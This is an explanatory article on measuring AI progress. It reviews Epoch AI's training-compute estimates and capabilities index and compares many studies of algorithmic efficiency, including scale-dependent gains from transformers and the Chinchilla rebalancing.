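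Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence labels, which stand for 90% confidence intervals. At fivefold growth a year, each possible error is equivalent to some months of progress along the trend:

| Label | Typical evidence | Possible error in either direction | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reported compute, or only utilisation assumed | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Likely | Some further details missing | 10-fold | 17 months |
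| Speculative | Chips or training time mostly inferred | 31-fold | 26 months |

GPT-4 is in the last category. Taken literally, the label means that its training compute could be anywhere from about twice GPT-3's to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than Epoch's estimate for any known model. The upper end is hard to believe, because reaching it in 90 days would have taken more than 700,000 A100s. The label describes a type of evidence and probably overstates the uncertainty about GPT-4.

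These errors distort a trend fitted to many models less, because independent errors partly cancel out. They would not cancel if Epoch misjudged all the secretive companies in the same direction, and those companies train many of the largest models.

Even when a company discloses almost nothing about a training run, data centres may provide evidence of its scale. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, along with other evidence, to estimate that training took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and lasted 90 to 165 days. The high ends of both ranges together imply 4.6 times as much chip time as the low ends.

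Epoch can also estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of scores against training compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate more stable. Epoch used this method to estimate that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The method overestimates compute for companies with unusually good algorithms, so Epoch tries to compare models of similar efficiency. It also warns that using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores would be circular.

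Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked developers to publish their own training compute figures, partly because researchers need them to work out how much progress has come from scale and how much from new algorithms.

### Growth up to 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives a rate of 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for notable AI models of all kinds.

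Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. The cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured rate. Cotra had expected the growth in spending to slow sharply after 2025.

The first model that Epoch estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The largest known training run it lists is Grok 4, released that July, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have said little about the compute used to train their 2026 models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for one of them, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

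If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Enough hardware exists for a run close to that size. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Running all of it for 90 days at 35% utilisation would give 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but would leave no capacity for other work.

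There are some signs that growth in training compute could slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because the leading companies can buy a larger share of the chips or train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would no longer make economic sense. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing made up for it, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

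The top AI companies can't make up for slow chip production forever by taking a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, they may take up much more of the world's supply within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on chip production. They had not reached that point in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

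Growth in training compute has already appeared to slow once, when OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this mainly to OpenAI shifting its priorities to the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason. Those stages were giving better returns, but OpenAI could not yet scale them up to GPT-4.5's level of compute.

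### The Epoch Capabilities Index

GPT-5 was nevertheless the much better model, which training compute alone would not have shown. A single benchmark is not enough to measure this progress over many years, because models tend to reach the top of each one within one to three years. A benchmark cannot distinguish between models that all score nearly 100%, as strong models do on old tests, or nearly zero, as weak models do on new ones.

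The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins many benchmarks into one scale. It adapts a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind it, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers took part. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

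C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all three at once from the whole table of scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models' results connect their benchmarks.

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on the steeper one, ARC-AGI, and 59% on the other, WeirdML.

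The index is calculated without assumptions about training compute, so researchers can compare the two without circular reasoning. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, about 12 points below GPT-5, although GPT-4.5 had the larger training run. Grok 4, which had the largest training run with a public estimate, scores 146.9.

On Epoch's index, leading models without special training in reasoning gained about 6 points a year, while the leading reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that AI could complete, so 14 points would be about a sevenfold increase. Training compute shows no matching acceleration, so its fivefold trend does not reflect one of the largest changes in AI since 2020.

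The ECI still doesn't directly measure usefulness. It reduces a model's abilities to one number, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Companies can also train their models to do well on popular tests. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two with the highest ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

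### How the framing spread

Other researchers soon studied the same quantities. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict three of the inputs to Bio Anchors: the cost of the largest training run, the price of computation and the gain in training efficiency for image classifiers. Thompson's FutureTech group at MIT studies how progress depends on computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the group's researchers published in 2025, measures innovations by the compute they save.

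Daniel Kokotajlo, whose thought experiment imagined 10^35 FLOP being available in 2020, went on to lead the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fictional company's models by their training compute. The first model, set in late 2025, is trained with 10^27 FLOP, twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, backed by more than 30 governments, also used training compute to describe the pace of AI and gave the same growth rate as Epoch, fivefold a year.

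The agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share data and people. Tamay Besiroglu worked at FutureTech before co-founding Epoch, and Thompson advised the new institute. If Epoch's estimates for undisclosed models were too high, the same error could appear in a scenario, an academic paper and a government-backed report without anyone remeasuring the compute.

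## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency since 2020

Unlike training compute, algorithmic efficiency cannot be observed directly, so researchers infer it by comparing how much compute different models use to reach the same performance. Their central estimates of its growth range from 1.6-fold to about 60-fold per year.

### Retraining networks to a fixed target

The most direct method is to pick an old level of performance and train newer networks until they reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown chose the level AlexNet set in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained about a dozen later architectures to that accuracy and counted the FLOP each used.

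The most efficient model, EfficientNet from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass took half as many operations. This gain over seven years means efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. The 44-fold figure depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

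Efficiency improved at a similar rate for a higher level of accuracy on the same photographs, but much faster in translation. In 2017, the transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled every six months.

Retraining measures only the progress made after somebody first reaches the target. AlexNet was itself a large advance, but Hernandez and Brown did not try to estimate how much compute earlier methods would have needed to match it. They guessed that enlarging DQN, a program that learned Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They therefore thought that the 44-fold figure was probably an underestimate.

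### Fitting a formula to many models

Researchers can estimate algorithmic progress without retraining models by fitting a scaling law, in which efficiency grows over time, to published results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to ImageNet and found that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They estimated each factor's contribution to progress using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the effect of adding a factor over every possible order. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarizes the result as roughly 45% from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data.

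Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to text. They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and let both parameters and data become more effective each year:

L = A ÷ (N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(d(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates n and d measure how fast methods improve at using parameters and data, respectively, so a later model behaves as if it had more parameters and training text than it does. The formula omits the irreducible loss E, which the data could not determine well.

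Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (n + d) years. The preferred fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or 0.7 years, so n + d is about 0.99 and effective compute grows by a factor of e^0.99, or 2.7, each year.

The fit used 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, with scores on three standard text datasets. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. The preferred version has a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives nearly the same central estimate, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

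Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain half that large, and Ho and colleagues warn that some innovations may help only at certain scales. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so they attribute most of the improvement to scale, with algorithms contributing 5 to 40%. They estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress, though the interval runs from 3.3 to 46.

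### Following the cheapest model at each level

The next studies used more recent models and broader tests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. It is Aaron Scher's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher took capability scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and training compute from Epoch. For each of several scores, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that score.

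The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. The weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, is 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, or nearly 60-fold. The median is safer because a single level with a slope of about 30,000-fold a year pulls up the average. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a similar method to Epoch's capability scores. Its estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper also shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that monthly gain over a year would imply progress of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

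The paper's main estimate uses a different calculation. It assumes that capability, C, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability grows with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models from all developers, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

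The estimate depends heavily on k, which is based on only 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives an efficiency gain of fourfold a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Capability rose less with compute in Llama 3.1, so more of the industry's progress is attributed to better methods. With all the uncertainty included, the estimate ranges from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold a year. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20-fold.

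*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, 10% more training compute went with a horizon about 4.5% longer. Dividing the growth rate of the horizon by 0.454 therefore gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of physical compute leaves algorithmic progress. The paper estimates this progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. Unlike the estimate by Ho and colleagues, this figure includes some gains from post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text.

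### Differences between developers

Time-based formulas treat everyone's methods in a given year as equally good. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much developers differ. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. They then fitted:

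log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

An effect of size δ in any of the last three terms is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ ÷ 0.79). The effect for the latest period is 0.69, so progress shared by the whole field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

That gain over the whole window would be roughly 3.5-fold a year, since the midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart. But the regression is a poor basis for a yearly rate. The effect for the middle period is 0.70, almost exactly the same as for the last, so all the shared progress falls between the first two periods.

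The differences between developers are larger. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as a baseline group of small developers, while Microsoft and Nvidia were about 60 times as efficient. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. These factors can reflect errors in the compute estimates as well as real differences in skill.

Progress was fastest at modest levels of capability. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold over the study period among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to training compute.

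That last figure relies on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which they put at 10^27.6, or 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The high ends of Epoch's ranges for the model's chips and training time would give only about 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation, an eighth as much. Using the lower number in their equation would reduce the contribution of scale from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the total rise of 2.5 in log-odds since Llama 2. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis without the most speculative compute estimates.

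### A contest with data and size held fixed

The slowest estimated rate of progress comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model of about 124 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as quickly as they can. The organizers publish the code and running time of every record, so the evidence is much better documented than for commercial models.

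Although the contest measures wall-clock time, nearly all the improvement has come from using fewer operations. Faster software accounts for a factor of only about 1.1. Between GPT-2's original training in 2019 and 2026, the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year. Contestants can't change the data or make the model much larger, so they can't benefit from better text or from methods that work only at large scale. A rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year. Some of the tricks may work only for this contest, so even the 1.6-fold rate may not carry over fully to larger models.

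### The estimates compared

The table converts halving times into yearly factors. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals unless the table says otherwise.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Formula fitted to ImageNet results | Decade to 2022 | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
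| Ho and colleagues | Formula fitted to text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| MIRI, median | Cheapest model at each capability level | 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–200× (80%, Scher's overall view, centred on 20×) |
| MIRI, weighted | Same | 2023–2025 | About 60× | Same |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Capability scores and Llama families | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× (range across families) |
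| Same, direct method | Cheapest model in each capability range | 2023–2025 | 10× | 2–400× (range) |
| Same, regression | Capability against compute and date | 2023–2025 | 20× | 7–40× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 2022–2025 | 7.5× over the whole window | None given |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Fixed loss, data and model size | 2019–2026 | 1.6× | None given |

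All the yearly estimates, including those from the narrowest tests, are higher than the 30% that Cotra and Davidson assumed, but they otherwise differ widely. When Ho later recalculated the interval for the 2024 language study with updated data, it widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is how much better methods improve the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly, but measuring frontier progress requires a counterfactual. Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute by asking how much compute it would have taken to scale up the methods of 2012 until they matched the systems of 2018, with more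 data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that".

Catch-up can be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's output. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven months earlier, with roughly a twelfth of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of more than 50-fold a year, but it doesn't mean that the best model of 2025 was 50 times as efficient as the best of 2024. At the frontier, however, extra compute may bring such small returns that a lab would need a very large amount of it to match the gain from a better method.

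Catch-up progress indicates how soon a smaller company, or a malicious group, could train a model as capable as today's best. Forecasts like Cotra's and Davidson's need the frontier rate, because they estimate when the largest training run will pass a level that no model has reached. Using Scher's 16-fold or 60-fold figure in such a forecast would probably make its dates much too early.

### Benchmarks and thin data

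Narrow tests can overstate or understate efficiency gains. If developers train models to do well on popular benchmarks, the compute needed for a given score falls faster than the compute needed for useful work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models did better on the published ones by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, a difference small enough to be chance. This suggests such training explains little of the gap between threefold and 20-fold estimates, although companies could also be improving their models at benchmark-like tasks in general.

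The shortage of data is probably the larger problem. A study needs each model's release date, training compute and score on a test that stays in use for years, and few models have all three. Methods that track the model using the least compute at each level of performance are especially vulnerable to error, because underestimating the compute of one training run can change the whole trend.

### Selection bias

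In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), the economist Parker Whitfill points out that companies choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are. A formula that assumes equally good methods across the field in each year will therefore attribute progress to the wrong cause, and more data alone would not solve this problem.

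If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, their models do better for both reasons, but the formula attributes the whole advantage to data. It therefore overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If companies with good methods instead use less data because they can lead the market without more, the formula underestimates the effect of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

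Whitfill thinks it is hard to know which effect is stronger. He ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study and set the true rate at 45% a year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed companies differ.

His more alarming calculation compares two estimates of β, the exponent for data. It is about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit and about 0.37 in the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, which used experiments with fixed methods. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, the larger value would make the estimated rate nine times lower. Applied to the whole estimate, that would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, equivalent to a gain of only about 12% a year.

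This correction is probably far too large. Whitfill acknowledges that the two formulas differ in more than their data. For example, Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss, which by itself makes the exponents smaller, because the curve has to flatten in some other way. Kaplan's law, which also had no irreducible loss, had an exponent of only 0.050 for compute. Leaving out the term also shrinks the estimated effect of time, so the ratio between that effect and the exponents can stay much the same. Ho and colleagues found that including it hardly changed their halving time. But the basic objection remains, and it applies to nearly every estimate drawn from published models. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithms themselves.

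### Post-training and a best guess

Post-training is even harder to measure, because developers publish very little about its compute use. A 2026 newsletter post by Anson Ho for Epoch AI collects the few available figures. A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues found that individual techniques usually improved performance by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Early reasoning models gained about a factor of 10 on difficult science and mathematics questions. Anthropic's safety policy gives an informal rate of threefold a year, without explaining it.

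These figures don't combine into a yearly rate, because techniques overlap and a method that greatly improves performance in mathematics may do little for other work. But the figures suggest that estimates confined to pre-training, such as Ho and colleagues' 2.7-fold, are too low for recent models.

Ho's own best guess, counting all training compute, is that efficiency grows about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says Whitfill's objection could be devastating for his earlier paper. He still thinks growth of several-fold a year is likely, because different approaches and simple comparisons both support it. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain a year.

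Several-fold growth a year seems well supported, but the evidence for 10-fold growth is weak. Ho's figure is higher than most estimates that try to separate algorithms from scale. It relies partly on catch-up studies and on an allowance for post-training that nobody has measured well. The two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report* is closer to what the better-controlled studies found.

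Even moderate uncertainty about the yearly rate becomes enormous when it compounds. If efficiency had doubled every year since 2020, matching Grok 4's 2025 training run with 2020 methods would take 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. It would take 5 × 10^31 if efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, and 1.6 × 10^35 if it had grown 50-fold, which is past the median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The upper figure is unlikely because Ho's interval describes recent progress, which may have been faster than in 2020. But even a forecaster who knows Grok 4's physical compute to within a factor of three may be unable to estimate its effective compute to within a factor of a thousand.

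## Whether algorithmic progress is one multiplier

Nearly all estimates of algorithmic efficiency assume that an innovation cuts compute by the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one, and effective compute depends on this assumption. In November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group published *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, with experiments suggesting that the assumption fails for the innovations that mattered most. They presented the paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and have since revised several of its main figures.

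### Parallel and steeper curves

The part of a model's loss that better training can remove usually falls as a power of compute. Suppose it is A × C^(−a) for an old method and B × C^(−b) for a new one. Setting the old method's loss with compute C equal to the new method's with C/f(C) gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a equals b, C drops out and the gain is constant, so the two methods are parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If b is larger, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute. If b is smaller, the gain shrinks with compute and eventually becomes a loss. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) mentions a possible example of this last case, a study which found that filtering out poor training data helps small runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

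### Small gains in small models

Gundlach's team began with ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced a single component with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the improvements turned out to be small:

| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main computation, not after it | 1.87× |
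| Adam, which sets a separate step size for each parameter, over plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05× |

Even these figures overstate the total. When the researchers reverted four components together to approximate the original 2017 transformer, the separate gains implied a 3.55-fold difference in efficiency, but the actual difference was 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it.

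The same thing happened when they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the recurrent design that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the gains from the separate improvements predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. So even at a single scale, multiplying the gains from individual innovations can badly overstate their combined effect.

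### Two innovations that grow with scale

A total gain below tenfold is far smaller than the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. To test whether the gains grow with compute, Gundlach's team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million, all on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate for each design and size, then fitted a power law to the best results.

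The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the 2017-style one, so their lines are nearly parallel, but it was only 0.067 for the LSTM. Since 1 − 0.067/0.093 is about 0.28, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. On the fitted curves, this advantage rises from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold and then 77-fold as the loss falls.

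The other scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's. Gundlach's team calculated this gain without training any models. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss as correct, worked out the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, and asked how much compute the Chinchilla split would need to match it. Their equation gives these gains:

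| Training compute under Kaplan's rule | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18× |

Kaplan's mistake therefore wasted almost no compute in runs around 10^19 FLOP and wasted a lot only in much larger ones, which helps explain why nobody corrected it until 2022. The gain from correcting it first shrinks and then grows as runs get larger, so no constant multiplier could represent it.

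### Reconstructing the historical gain

The researchers then estimated the gain from each change at the compute that leading models used. By 2023 the total gain over an LSTM was 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rebalancing a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts models. The researchers did not test these models and used a twofold gain taken from other studies.

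Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. The logarithms of 352 and 3.7 are 2.55 and 0.57, and together they make up 88% of the logarithm of 3,360, which is 3.53. The two innovations thus account for most of the reconstructed progress, and most of their value came from using them at scale. The revision changed the total a good deal but hardly affected this share:

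| Result | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| The same gain predicted by multiplying separate improvements | 16.7× | 21.7× |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share of the log gain from scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still gives the older total. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times the latest reconstructed total, a gap twice as large as in the first version. Better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain some of the gap.

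### The same models measured against two baselines

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer four times, each time with ten times more compute and no new ideas. To keep up, an LSTM would need 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times, more compute at every step. Its disadvantage therefore grows 2.4-fold each time. If it starts at 100-fold, the results look like this:

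| Training compute | Efficiency relative to an LSTM | Efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 100× | 2× |
| 10^21 FLOP | 240× | 2× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 600× | 2× |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,450× | 2× |

The models show rapid, exponential algorithmic progress when compared with LSTMs but none when compared with ordinary transformers, over which their gain is a constant twofold. Both measurements are correct. In the first version of the paper, a similar series trained along the historical compute trend improved by about 63% a year against an LSTM and not at all against an ordinary transformer. Fast progress relative to an old method therefore doesn't guarantee that today's methods are still improving.

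### Extrapolating from small runs

The largest experiment used only about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17, so the reconstruction extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents have large effects. When Gundlach's team varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of it.

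The LSTM's exponent is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which older LSTM recipes recommended, lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Better LSTM settings might reduce the transformer's advantage further. Earlier studies also disagree about whether architecture changes the exponent. A speech study found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, but another study, comparing transformers with hybrids of the two, found little difference.

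The treatment of mixture-of-experts models may err in the opposite direction. Forethought cites two later studies in which the advantage of these models over ordinary transformers grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The estimates differ, but if either is right, the reconstruction understates how much progress depends on scale.

The NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small model to a fixed loss, provides a partial check. Gundlach notes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that the speedrun's rate of progress, about 1.6-fold a year, almost matches the rate that the earlier paper's first version gave for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. But the earlier paper's rate is an average over 2012 to 2023, which includes the switch to transformers. For 2019 to 2023 alone, its experiments account for only a 2.85-fold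 gain, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8-fold. Tricks that work only in the contest may explain part of the gap, but Gundlach also thinks the earlier paper probably missed some innovations.

### Byrnes's analysis and Ho's response

Steven Byrnes went further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He estimated that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm had raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Cotra and Davidson had assumed about the same rate, but the match does not show they were right, because Byrnes's figure excludes better data and several other kinds of progress.

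Byrnes explained the faster estimates with an example. Suppose transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Even if nobody improved an algorithm in those seven years, he argued, Ho and colleagues' method would show an extra tenfold gain. A commenter replied that Ho and colleagues' data include many models of different sizes and dates after 2018, so a statistical fit should show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. This is right in principle, but compute and date rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula also gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents, so it cannot directly represent transformers gaining more from scale.

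Byrnes also doubted the claim by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, because he suspected double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other, and its engineers might then restore it to 60%. The company could call that a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But an outsider who multiplies the larger number of chips by the usual utilisation has already counted that gain as physical compute.

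As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open project that matched GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks in early 2026. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. He suggested that the reduction might come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and 8-fold better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account was plausible and did not measure them separately.

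Byrnes has never trained a large language model, and he more than doubled his estimate for the core algorithm after readers criticized an earlier draft. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* had not tested, including an optimizer that the reader thought was worth a factor of two by itself. One of the paper's researchers replied that it covered only innovations up to mid-2023. Byrnes's figure for the whole period since 2018 therefore rests partly on guesses about the field's most active years.

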